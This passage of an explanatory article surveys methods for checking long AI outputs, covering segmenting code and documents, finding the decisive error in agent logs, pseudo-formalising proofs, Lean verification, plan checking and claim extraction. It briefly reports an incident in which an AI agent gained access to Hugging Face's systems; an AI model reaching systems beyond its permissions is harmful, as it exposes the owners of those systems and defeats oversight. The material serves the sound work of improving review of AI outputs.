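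The gain varied widely. GPT-3.5's recall on cross-site scripting doubled, from 19% to 38%, while GPT-4's recall on path traversal rose only from 60% to 66%. The best block size also varied. Five of the six models found the most cross-site scripting with blocks of 500 characters, about half the length of a typical function. For path traversal, the two GPT-4 models did best with blocks of 6,500.

Precision fell, mostly because the blocks lacked context. For example, a line that builds a database query from a user's input looks dangerous if the code that makes the input safe is in another block. The models then reported a vulnerability that wasn't there.

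The gain in recall may come partly from collecting more answers, not only from shorter text. With the one-line answer format, a file of 20,000 characters got one answer when it was left whole and 40 when it was cut into blocks of 500. The researchers also picked the best block size after seeing the results on the same files, which makes the improvement look larger than a new user should expect.

On financial documents, splitting made the overall result slightly worse. He, Gu and colleagues compared whole documents with chunks on FinED-Bench, using small models in five configurations. Two column labels in their results table appear to be swapped in the half that covers chunks. As printed, those figures contradict the paper's text, which says that asking for all types of error at once gives a higher F1 than asking for one type at a time. With the labels corrected, the averages for the best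 prompts are:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 36.9% | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| Chunks | 32.2% | 29.4% | 28.9% |

If the printed labels are right, F1 for chunks is 20.1%, so whole documents score higher either way. The researchers say this is because many of the planted errors are conflicts between distant passages, which a judge can't see in an isolated chunk. Recall still rose slightly with chunks, which suggests that the models found more of the local errors, but the paper doesn't report those separately.

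The same experiment also tested splitting the task by error type instead of splitting the text. When models read the whole document and looked for one type of error per request, they found more of the real errors (average recall rose from 28.5% to 36.7%) but also raised many more false alarms (precision fell from 36.9% to 15.8%).

### Finding the wrong step in an action log

An AI agent that browses the web or edits files leaves a log of its actions, which can be far longer than a report. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a security incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on repeated readings they found evidence they had missed earlier.

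Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compared ways of searching such logs. They collected 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several AI agents work together. In each log, experts marked the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. GPT-4o then looked for it in three ways:

- *All at once.* The judge reads the whole log and names a step.
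- *Step by step.* The judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- *Binary search.* The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 220 failed runs, using more complete logs that also recorded the instructions and information each agent had received. The table shows how often each method identified the right step when the judge was also given the correct answer to the task.

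| Method | Zhang and colleagues, automatically built systems | Zhang and colleagues, hand-built system | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 5.3% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |

The two studies disagree about which method is best. In the logs from automatically built systems, which have at most ten steps, reading everything at once did worse than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time. The hand-built system had only 58 logs, so the differences in that column amount to about one log. In its longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were almost never right.

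Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reading did worse in their study because their logs have more steps, which made the judge's later requests too long. This can't be the whole explanation, because one system appears in both studies with about 29 steps on average in each. But the added inputs do make every step longer. The studies also had different rules for assigning blame. If an agent made a mistake that a later agent was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues counted the later agent's failure as the decisive step.

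In their experiments, removing context (the agents' inputs and the description of the system) reduced the accuracy of all-at-once reading from 28% to 16%. A judge that could choose which parts of the log to open was right 30% of the time, and 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspect step to test its guess.

Reading the whole log at once is better than reading it step by step for finding the general area of an error. On the hand-built system's logs, Zhang and colleagues found that whole-log reading came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. They then combined the two methods by having the judge name the agent at fault from the whole log, then go through only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy on the exact step from 8% to 12%, at 1.7 times the cost of step-by-step reading.

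In binary search, one wrong choice by the judge discards the half that contains the error. In a log of 64 steps, the judge has to choose the right half six times in a row, so if it is right 80% of the time, it reaches the error in only 0.8^6, or 26%, of logs. Progressive halving avoids this problem by checking both halves. Binary search also assumes that there is an error to find, which is reasonable for a failed task but not for an output that may be sound.

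A judge that chooses which parts of a log to open may leave most of it unread. Raj and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens. The model read only about 20,000 tokens of distinct text before giving its first answer. They then prompted it three more times to challenge its answer and look for unexamined evidence.

On 50 longer logs, with a median of 286,000 tokens, these prompts raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.47 to 0.61, while only asking it to reconsider gave 0.48. For GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.57, so the instruction to look further added nothing beyond asking it to reconsider. Opus 4.8's gain disappeared in the longest third of the logs. On short logs, where there was little left to read, further prompting often made the answers worse; for example, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one set fell from 52% to 44%.

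These results support assigning segments to judges when every part of an output needs checking. Assignment ensures that every segment is opened, though a judge may still read a segment badly.

Tests with planted errors can make isolated segments look more informative than they are. *ReCast* (2026) reports that *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' collection, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by planting one error in a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the planted error in 95% to 100% of the runs from two agent systems. GPT-4.1 scored 59% on one of them. In that system's logs, no reasoning appears after the faulty step, so always choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A reviewer could score well on such a test without understanding how the steps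 fit together.

### The cost in false alarms

Every segment gives the reviewer another chance to object to something sound. If a reviewer raises a false alarm on a share f of sound segments, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound output of m segments is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound segments, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound output with 40 segments is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. With ten segments, the chance is 18%. To keep it at 10% with 40 segments, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one in every 380 sound segments.

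The formula can overstate the problem because false alarms are not fully independent. In the proof experiment, GPT-5-mini rejected 8% of sound proofs with a single check. Seven independent checks with the same error rate would reject about 45%, but halving rejected only 15%. Some proofs were probably too short for all seven checks, and the judge may raise fewer false alarms on a part than on a whole proof.

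Having a second reviewer check each objection considerably reduces the number of sound outputs rejected. Suppose the second reviewer upholds one false alarm in five. The false-alarm rate per segment falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the share of sound outputs rejected falls from 55% to 15%. The second check also dismisses some real flaws. If the first reviewer finds 80% of flaws and the second upholds 95% of those objections, together they catch 76%. The second reviewer should see the whole output, because missing context caused most of the false alarms in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment.

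### Choosing a segment size

No single segment size suits every output. Small segments focus the reviewer's attention, but they leave out context and create more chances for false alarms. They work well for errors visible in a single sentence, such as a wrong unit or an impossible date. But the reviewer can't see that a theorem's conditions don't hold without also reading the passage that states them.

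A reasonable starting point is the smallest segment that contains a complete unit, such as a whole function, or a table with the paragraphs that discuss it. Repeating the last paragraph of each segment at the start of the next makes a cut less likely to separate a claim from its justification.

A team can then test this size with planted flaws. It should try the starting size, a smaller one and a larger one, and compare recall and false alarms with those from reviews of the whole output. Three precautions make the comparison fairer:

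- Check the whole output several times as well, at about the same total cost. Otherwise the segments may seem better only because the reviewer had more attempts.
- Choose the size on one set of outputs and measure its performance on another.
- Include flaws that span two segments, in a realistic proportion. A test with only local flaws will favour small segments.

The best segment size may depend on the reviewer. In Sovrano and colleagues' experiment, weaker models often gained more from splitting than stronger ones. A team that switches to a stronger reviewer may find that larger segments, or no splitting, work best. Progressive halving partly avoids the choice by trying several sizes on every output.

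The popular limit of 200 to 400 lines per code review is in effect a segment size for human reviewers, though the evidence for it is weak. Splitting alone won't stop reviewers from neglecting the end if they read all the segments in order in one sitting. Giving each reviewer a different order, or different segments, would at least prevent the same part from always coming last.

### What a reviewer can't see in segments

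A reviewer who sees each segment in isolation can't find a flaw that spans segments, and showing the reviewer the whole output only partly solves this. In their experiment, Huang, Tang and colleagues prompted the judge to check that each part relied only on the problem and on earlier proven steps, but not to check whether a later part contradicted it.

Reviewing by segment can also fail to check whether the output does what it was supposed to do. The prompt for the whole proof asked whether the solution reached the required conclusion, but the prompt for a part did not, so every part of a correct proof of the wrong statement could pass. Fixed chunks offer no protection against this, but progressive halving offers some because it starts by checking the whole proof.

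Omissions are hard to see for a similar reason. If a building plan never mentions a required permit, each page may be fine on its own, and no segment contains the flaw.

Some mistakes look reasonable until their consequences appear. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the judge located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of the log and 52% of those in the last third. They suggest that a bad early plan becomes apparent only when later steps fail. A reviewer who sees only the plan would have even less evidence of the mistake.

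A review by segments also needs at least one reader who sees the whole output and has separate instructions. That reader should check whether the output answers the original request, whether anything is missing, and whether figures, definitions and assumptions stay the same throughout.

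## Checking how the steps depend on one another

A reader with the whole output could compare every pair of passages, but in an argument the most important comparisons are between a step and the earlier steps it relies on. The reader needs a record of which earlier steps each step relies on, and has to check that each earlier result establishes what the later step takes from it.

### How a step can look sound and still fail

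A late step can be good reasoning from a premise that the output never established. This can happen in several ways:

- *A stronger form.* The step uses more than the earlier result showed. In the heat-equation proof from First Proof, a result that holds "almost everywhere" became one that holds "everywhere".
- *Another definition.* Section 2 of a report counts as customers only people who bought something in the past year. Section 9 multiplies that number by the average spending of everyone with an account.
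- *Lapsed conditions.* A proof treats even and odd numbers as separate cases. It shows something on the assumption that n is even, then uses it after that case has ended, when n could be odd.

The late passage may give no sign of the problem. The reader has to go back and compare the exact wording.

Results from outside the output can fail in the same way. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found this in proofs that their phrase search had missed. In one, Gemini used a published formula as if an extra factor in the problem made no difference, although the question was about that factor. They estimate that comparing each named theorem's conditions with the proof's setting would have caught three of the four missed proofs. The fourth named no theorem and expanded an expression by the rules of ordinary algebra, which don't apply to the objects in that problem.

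### Rewriting a proof as modules

*Pseudo-formalisation* makes these links explicit before anyone checks them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use a language model to put a proof into a fixed structure while keeping it in ordinary mathematical prose. The method has five steps:

1. *Rewrite.* The model divides the proof into *modules*, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument. The model then compares the modules with the original and tries again if they differ.
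2. *Record the links.* The rewrite shows which other modules each proof uses and which assumptions each module inherits from the part of the proof around it.
3. *Check each module.* A judge sees the module, the assumptions in force, and the statements of the modules it uses, but not their proofs. It takes those statements as true and checks that their conditions hold here and that the conclusion follows.
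4. *Merge the objections.* A *calibrator*, which is another request to the model, compares the objections with the original proof. It drops those that are trivial or that apply only to the rewrite, and it can add flaws that the module checks missed.
5. *Repeat.* The process can run several times, and one confirmed error in any run is enough to reject the proof.

Taking earlier modules as true is safe because each gets its own check. If every module is right given the ones it uses, then the modules that use nothing are right, so the modules that use only those are right, and so on up to the final theorem. This argument fails if modules depend on each other in a circle. If lemma 4 uses lemma 7 and lemma 7 uses lemma 4, both can pass even though the proof has established neither, so the format forbids circular dependencies.

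This arrangement also shows where an error began. A module that correctly uses a false lemma passes its own check, and only the false lemma fails.

The judge also reads no more for a late module than for an early one. Suppose each premise list, conclusion and proof has at most L characters, and a module inherits assumptions through at most D levels. Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for one check is at most about

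L(L + D + 1)

characters, however many modules the proof has. This bound is far too loose to be a practical guide, since modules of 1,000 characters with three levels would allow about a million characters per check. But in the competition proofs that the researchers measured, the text per check did not grow with the length of the proof.

One of their examples is a solution to the sixth problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution shows that a certain set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but has one positive and one negative member. In the rewrite, the judge saw the exact earlier statement beside the lemma and rejected the lemma.

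### How many more flaws it finds

The most demanding test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch. Three were sound, and referees had identified 24 errors in the other 13. An objection counted only if it correctly identified where the error was and why it was an error. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalisation had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for a judge that read the ordinary proof. The difference in recall is about three errors, so it could be due to chance. Further runs raised recall to 0.71 with pseudo-formalisation but barely changed it for the ordinary judge.

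The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods left about 40% of the errors uncaught even after eight runs. Pseudo-formalisation found more of them and made fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of the unmatched objections may have been right. On the other hand, an objection counted as a match if it named the right theorem, even if its reason was wrong. (An appendix gives the final number of papers as 35, which contradicts the main text and is itself a cross-segment flaw.)

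On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. Pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on the competition problems:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite not compared with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, about a quarter cheaper |
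| Judge reads the whole rewrite at once | Worse than the full method, better than the ordinary judge |
| No calibrator, all objections accepted | Worse than the ordinary judge |
| No rewrite, judge checks one original step at a time with the whole proof in view | Higher precision but lower recall, needing about 56 requests to match the recall of one ordinary check |
| No rewrite, judge sees one step and the problem only | Clearly the worst |

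Splitting alone doesn't explain the improvement. Without a rewrite, checking step by step was worse at finding errors than a single reading, unlike checking the fixed chunks that Huang, Tang and colleagues tested. Rewriting helped even when the judge read everything at once, perhaps because it turns vague claims into definite ones.

The calibrator may matter partly because of how this benchmark is scored. The benchmark counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, but module checks are designed to pass such steps. A user who wants to know only where each error began might lose less by leaving the calibrator out. The calibrator also reads the whole original proof and can report flaws it finds there, so the full method already includes a second review of the whole proof.

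### Flaws that the rewrite hides or creates

A model can remove a flaw while rewriting the proof. If the original asserts without argument that a set is finite, and the rewrite supplies a short argument, the judge may approve reasoning that the original never contained. The rewrite can also drop a condition, which leads the judge to report a gap that the original doesn't have.

Barkallah and colleagues' instructions address both risks. The comparison in step 1 looks for added arguments, missing content and changed notation. The calibrator has to grade the original, and may not excuse a gap because the rewrite filled it. But if the third rewrite of a competition proof still differs from the original, the process uses it anyway. The same model also writes the rewrite and compares it with the original, so it may misread a passage the same way twice. In the First Proof test, the researchers saved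 money by reusing one rewrite in every run, so repeated module checks could not find a flaw that the rewrite had removed.

A team can measure this loss by planting flaws in the original, for example by deleting a justification or changing "some" to "every", and checking whether each flaw is still there after the rewrite. The team can then distinguish flaws the rewrite removed from flaws the judge missed.

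The record of links may be incomplete too. The system in *Explorable Proofs* (2026), which helps readers work through written proofs, recovered 19 of 22 links in one proof. If a link is missing, the judge may not see the result that a step uses, or may never check that result's conditions. The method also assumes that a wrong proof has a particular wrong module, but people can build flawed arguments in which nobody can locate the flaw.

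Finally, as with segments, every module can pass even when the proof, though correct, is of the wrong theorem. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee note that in one First Proof question, a model replaced the polynomials with a related kind and solved a problem whose answer was already known. For their First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the proof was of the theorem the problem asked for.

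### Recording what each step may assume

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) keeps a proof's original text and has an AI agent write a detailed version of each step beside it. For each step, the agent lists the statements from the proof that the step uses, the outside results, and any routine background such as algebra. Assumptions made within a case drop off the list when the case ends. Every outside result needs its exact wording, a proof or a source, and a note on why it applies.

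The agent marks a step as *verified* only if the detailed version works and every outside result has support. It marks a step as *flawed* only if it can name a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem used outside its conditions. It then investigates that error again. All other steps stay *open*. The checker rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress on the open steps.

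Sun tested the checker on 21 proofs from First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three runs. A judge got credit for an invalid proof only if it called the proof invalid and pointed to a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
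| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's checker, using Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

The checker caught all 10 invalid proofs, while the same model reading whole proofs caught 8. But reading sentence by sentence without the lists gave as many correct verdicts as the checker did, 18 out of 21. With the lists, the checker caught one more invalid proof but accepted one fewer valid proof, which is very weak evidence that the lists help.

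A simpler change, to the wording of the request, worked even better. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when it was asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" rather than to say whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training, which is plausible because the problems and the experts' comments were public. The new wording may also have helped.

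The three valid proofs that the checker failed to verify all relied on unstated conventions. One assumed that a certain group was linear (that matrices can represent it), which specialists take for granted. The other two, on a different problem, needed the diagonal entries of a matrix to be positive. They normally are, but the stated condition also allowed zeros. When Sun gave the checker the reference solution and the problem's conditions, it verified the proof about the group.

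These results can still help a reader, because they identify an assumption that an expert could confirm quickly. A review should therefore list "could not verify" separately from "wrong".

### Conflicts between passages that don't use each other

A record of dependencies won't reveal every flaw that spans several segments. One clause of a contract may cap a company's liability while another removes the cap, without either mentioning the other. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychology studies from the early 1990s in which people also had trouble noticing contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart.

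Splitting a document among reviewers makes these flaws much harder to find, even if someone merges the reviews. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software agreement. In the agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Either one model read the whole document, or five copies of the model reviewed different sections and the system combined their reviews into one report.

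Nine of ten model configurations missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when they read the whole document, and between 74% and 100% when the work was split. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nearly all of them either way.

The section labels that Fukui gave the workers came from an earlier project and didn't match these documents, so Fukui corrected the labels for two documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. Detection fell from 87.5% with one reader to 15% with five.

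Some of the fall may have causes other than the splitting. In one transcript, the agents spent their last exchanges discussing the group's own behaviour instead of the contract. The sample was also small, at sixteen contradictions. Still, a fall was to be expected, because the design aimed to give the two halves of each contradiction to different workers. A combined report can read as if one person checked the whole document, even when no one did.

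One remedy, which any review by segments needs, is to read the whole document as well. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that writes long proofs in sections, following a plan of which sections depend on which. A local reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it uses. Several reviewers then read the assembled proof as one argument, alongside the local reviews. They look for results used under the wrong assumptions, notation that changes between sections, missing cases, and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. They also check whether a claim that a local reviewer disputed, or accepted only under a condition, is later treated as established.

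When two sections don't fit together, the objection refers to both the section that supplies the result and the one that uses it. This matters because the author could repair the mismatch either by proving a stronger result in the earlier section or by changing the later section to rely on a weaker one.

Stellar Colosseum has produced proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages. On 300 research-level theorems, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30% to 54%. But the system also explores many strategies and candidate proofs, and Lin and colleagues don't report a test without the whole-document pass, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from that pass.

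For a report or contract, a reviewer can also keep an index of figures, definitions, deadlines and duties, then compare the entries on each subject. Sixty entries form 1,770 pairs, but if they cover 20 subjects with three entries each, the reviewer needs to compare only 60 pairs. The main danger is that two passages use different names for the same thing, such as "liability" and "indemnity", and end up under different subjects.

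### Machine-checked proofs

Dependency checking is strictest in formal languages such as Lean, where the computer accepts a step only if it follows from the stated premises by fixed rules. A later step can't use a stronger version of a lemma than the one proved, because the computer compares the exact statements. It also can't change a definition unnoticed or use an assumption outside the case that introduced it.

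For example, on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says that writing such a version was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Readers who trust Lean don't have to check the individual steps.

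Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people must still confirm that the formal statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. OpenAI's theorem shows that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the force the crux of the matter. The theorem settles the official problem because two of its four versions, C and D, allow such a force. But it doesn't show whether the same thing can happen without an outside force, however carefully Lean has checked it.

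A formal statement can differ from the intended claim in less visible ways. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) warn that Lean may accept a statement that omits a condition, covers a different range of objects, or is *vacuous*, meaning true only because it applies to nothing. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are none. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a manual audit of seven formal versions that Lean had accepted found only four to be faithful. Of the other three, one left a central definition unfinished, one stated only half of an equivalence, and one reduced the central probability question to something trivial.

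A project can also compile while its main theorem rests on an unproved lemma, as *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out. Lean lets authors mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", and the gap may be several lemmas away from the theorem that depends on it.

AI reviewers may not be reliable enough to approve formal statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library of statistical learning theory, reports that three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI writing the library. The AI kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck any statement whose proof keeps failing. In *M2F* (2026), only a human expert can approve statements, because a model reviewer may share the blind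 spots of the model that wrote them. The expert found nothing to correct in the paper's textbook collections.

Mistakes in intermediate statements are less dangerous than mistakes in the final theorem, because later steps test them. In a project on the prime number theorem, an AI tool proved a misstated lemma. A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves Lean users' discussions, noted that AI tools may not notice when a lemma is suspiciously easy to prove, but that someone would have found the mistake when trying to use the lemma. No later step uses the final theorem, so people should read its statement most closely, along with every definition it relies on.

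Recording the final statement in a separate file beforehand prevents the proof's author from changing it later. But Jason Rute warned in another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the file may be wrong.

The checklist in *FaithSieve* (2026) helps compare a formal statement with the written one. It covers whether both are about the same objects, whether the implication runs in the same direction, and whether the formal version is trivial. A good average doesn't make up for one serious mismatch, such as proving the converse.

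Translation can also make a sound proof look wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates written proofs into Lean to check them. Of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A failed translation is therefore a reason to recheck the proof, but not enough to reject it.

### Checking a plan

The same approach can work for plans, but it has to account for later steps undoing what earlier steps achieved, whereas a lemma stays true once proved. The reviewer therefore has to record what each step requires and what it changes, including side effects.

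Suppose an AI system writes this plan for upgrading a clinic's booking software:

| Step | Needs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday: back up the database to disk B | 300 GB free on B | Backup on B |
| 2. Friday: tell patients that booking will close on Sunday | Nothing | Patients know |
| 3. Sunday: close online booking | Patients know | No new bookings |
| 4. Delete files more than a day old from B | Nothing | 400 GB free on B, **Friday's backup deleted** |
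| 5. Download the new software to B | 50 GB free on B | Installer on B |
| 6. Install it beside the old software | Installer on B | Both versions available |
| 7. Convert the database to the new format | New software, no new bookings | Old-format database gone |
| 8. Add the new appointment types | New-format database | New types available |
| 9. Make and remove test bookings | New types available | Test results |
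| 10. If a test fails, restore the old database | **Backup on B**, old software | Old-format database back |
| 11. Reopen booking | Tests passed or old database restored | New bookings possible |
| 12. If the tests passed, remove the old software | Tests passed | Old software gone |

For each need, the reviewer looks up the most recent earlier step that affected it. Step 10 needs the backup that step 1 created, but step 4 deleted it, so the clinic cannot recover if a test fails. A reviewer who only checks whether some earlier step made a backup would approve the plan. This method takes 12 lookups, one for each need in the table, whereas checking every pair of steps would take 66 comparisons.

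Step 4 looks harmless on its own, since clearing old files is a normal way to make room. A rehearsal might not reveal the problem either, because step 10 runs only if a test fails.

The reviewer finds a second flaw by stating more exactly what step 10 needs. It needs a backup that contains all the bookings, but booking stays open until Sunday, so Friday's backup would lack any made on Saturday. Moving the backup to just after step 4 solves both problems, but the reviewer then has to recheck the steps that the move affects. The backup takes 300 GB of the 400 GB of free space, which leaves enough for the 50 GB download in step 5.

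The check can miss problems if the table is wrong or incomplete. An AI filling in the table for its own plan may record that step 4 frees space but overlook what it deletes. For risky steps, the reviewer should look at the actual effect, for example by listing the files a command would delete before anyone runs it. There is little direct evidence for using the method this way. Barkallah and colleagues tested pseudo-formalisation only on mathematical proofs, although they expect its principles to carry over to other fields.

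### Checking code

Programmers can automate much of this work. A *type checker* examines code without running it and reports places where a function receives the wrong kind of data. If a change in the first file makes a function return a list instead of a number, the type checker can flag every later file that still uses the result as a number. It won't detect a mismatch between a function that returns metres and one that takes feet if both treat the value as an ordinary number. Giving each unit its own type lets the checker catch this too.

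Tests can catch a function that relies on something another function doesn't guarantee. Suppose one function returns a list in no particular order, and a later one searches it as if it were sorted. Both use the same type of list, so a type checker won't detect the error. An *integration test*, which runs the two functions together, can expose it if the first function returns an unsorted list during the test. A *unit test*, which checks one function on its own, may miss it, because programmers often replace the other function with a stand-in, and someone who expects a sorted list will probably write a stand-in that returns one.

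Some errors depend on the order of events, as in the clinic's plan. For example, a program may try to read a file that an earlier function has closed. Some compilers catch some of these errors, but a test can catch the rest only if it runs the operations in their real order. Programmers can also add an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if a condition it depends on is no longer true.

Running the code can reveal flaws that remain after a careful review of the reasoning. Lin and colleagues used Stellar Colosseum on 222 programming problems, and the system planned each solution as a set of linked subproblems. Without running its programs, it failed to solve nine of the problems. When it could also run them on sample and generated inputs and use the results to revise them, it failed to solve four.

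Tests have the same weakness as formal statements, because someone has to decide what the right result is. The discount bug in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment would pass a type check, but a test with a customer at membership level 2 would expose it. If an AI system misreads the discount rule and writes both the code and the test, however, the wrong code will pass. A person should therefore check the tests' expected results against the original request.

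## Extracting factual claims and checking each one

Comparing the parts of a report with one another won't expose a wrong figure that the report repeats consistently. Someone has to compare the report with outside evidence. The usual method is to turn the text into a list of factual claims and check them one at a time:

1. *Split.* Number the sentences, and record the page and heading of each.
2. *Select.* Keep whatever evidence could show to be true or false, and set aside opinions and advice.
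3. *Rewrite.* Turn what remains into claims that make sense without the report. Replace "it" and "the agency" with names, and keep every date, condition and "not".
4. *Find evidence.* Search for each claim separately, and save the exact passage that bears on it.
5. *Give a verdict.* Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. A failed search leaves it undecided.
6. *Trace it back.* Attach the verdict to the original sentence, so that the author can correct it. One unsupported claim makes the whole sentence unsupported.

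Each claim gets its own search and verdict, whether it appears on page 1 or page 60. Checking may still miss more errors late in the output, because a late sentence may rely on a definition from 50 pages earlier, and a rewrite of the sentence that omits the definition will lead to a search for the wrong thing. A team can test for this by planting false claims at several depths and comparing how many are caught at each.

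### One sentence through every stage

Suppose page 41 of an AI-written report contains this sentence:

> The 2024 evaluation did not find that the subsidy raised employment overall, but long-term unemployment in districts with a job centre fell from 8.1% to 6.9% between 2021 and 2023, an encouraging result for a scheme that costs $40 million a year.

"An encouraging result" is an opinion, so the selection stage removes it. Earlier pages explain that the scheme is the Northern Wage Subsidy and that the labour ministry evaluated it. The rewrite should then produce the claims in the first column:

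| Careful claim | Careless claim | What the careless claim loses |
|---|---|---|
| The labour ministry's 2024 evaluation did not find that the Northern Wage Subsidy raised employment overall | The subsidy raised employment overall | The "not" |
| In northern districts with a job centre, long-term unemployment fell from 8.1% to 6.9% between 2021 and 2023 | Long-term unemployment fell from 8.1% to 6.9% | The dates, the place and the condition |
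| The Northern Wage Subsidy costs $40 million a year | The subsidy costs $40 million | The period |

A checker will rightly reject the first careless claim, but this is a false alarm because the original sentence was sound. A subtler mistake would be "the evaluation found that the subsidy did not raise employment", which treats a lack of proof that the subsidy had an effect as proof that it had none.

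The second careless claim can hide a flaw. Suppose the ministry's tables give an unemployment rate of 8.1% for these districts in 2019, 7.2% in 2021 and 6.9% in 2023. The careful claim is false, because most of the fall came before 2021. The careless claim passes, because unemployment did fall over the whole period. If the search had returned national figures instead, the careless claim might have failed even though it is true of these districts.

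The verdict then goes back to page 41, where the author can replace 8.1% with 7.2% and reconsider whether the result is still encouraging.

A claim can also pass a check because of evidence about something else. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses a sentence that calls Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim says only that "Miller has been described as an architect", the checker may find a building architect called Miller and mark the claim as supported.

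### Methods for extracting claims

FActScore (2023), which later methods followed, splits a text into very small facts. It then scores the text by the share of those facts that the evidence supports, as *TriQua* (2026) explains. SAFE (2024) uses web search to find the evidence. In Metropolitansky and Larson's reconstruction of its search stage, a model writes five Google queries for each claim, refining them as it goes, and collects the top three results for each query.

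Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, covers only the first three stages. It gives the model the neighbouring sentences and, if available, the headings above them. It also looks for ambiguous sentences. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence. That avoids checking something the author didn't mean, but a review should send such sentences to a person, since the ambiguity may itself be a flaw.

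To test the selection stage, three annotators labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Claimify's results matched the labels on 92% of the sentences tested, and SAFE's on 65%. SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including more than 90% of those that contained none.

Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details within sentences, so extraction lost about one detail in eight before any checking began. VeriScore, a more cautious method, covered 56%. A model identified these details and labeled whether the claims covered them. The researchers reviewed 80 sentences and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.

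They also added any missing context to the claims and checked them again. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims and 13% of SAFE's. Some of those changes may be noise, because each version of a claim was checked with separate searches. The paper gives no cost per report.

### Checking long research reports

The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a whole paper or several papers, so a checker that reads only search snippets may not find it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval, which checks whole sentences to avoid errors in extracting claims. For each sentence, the system reads the full report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then looks in each document for details that the summary left out, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence.

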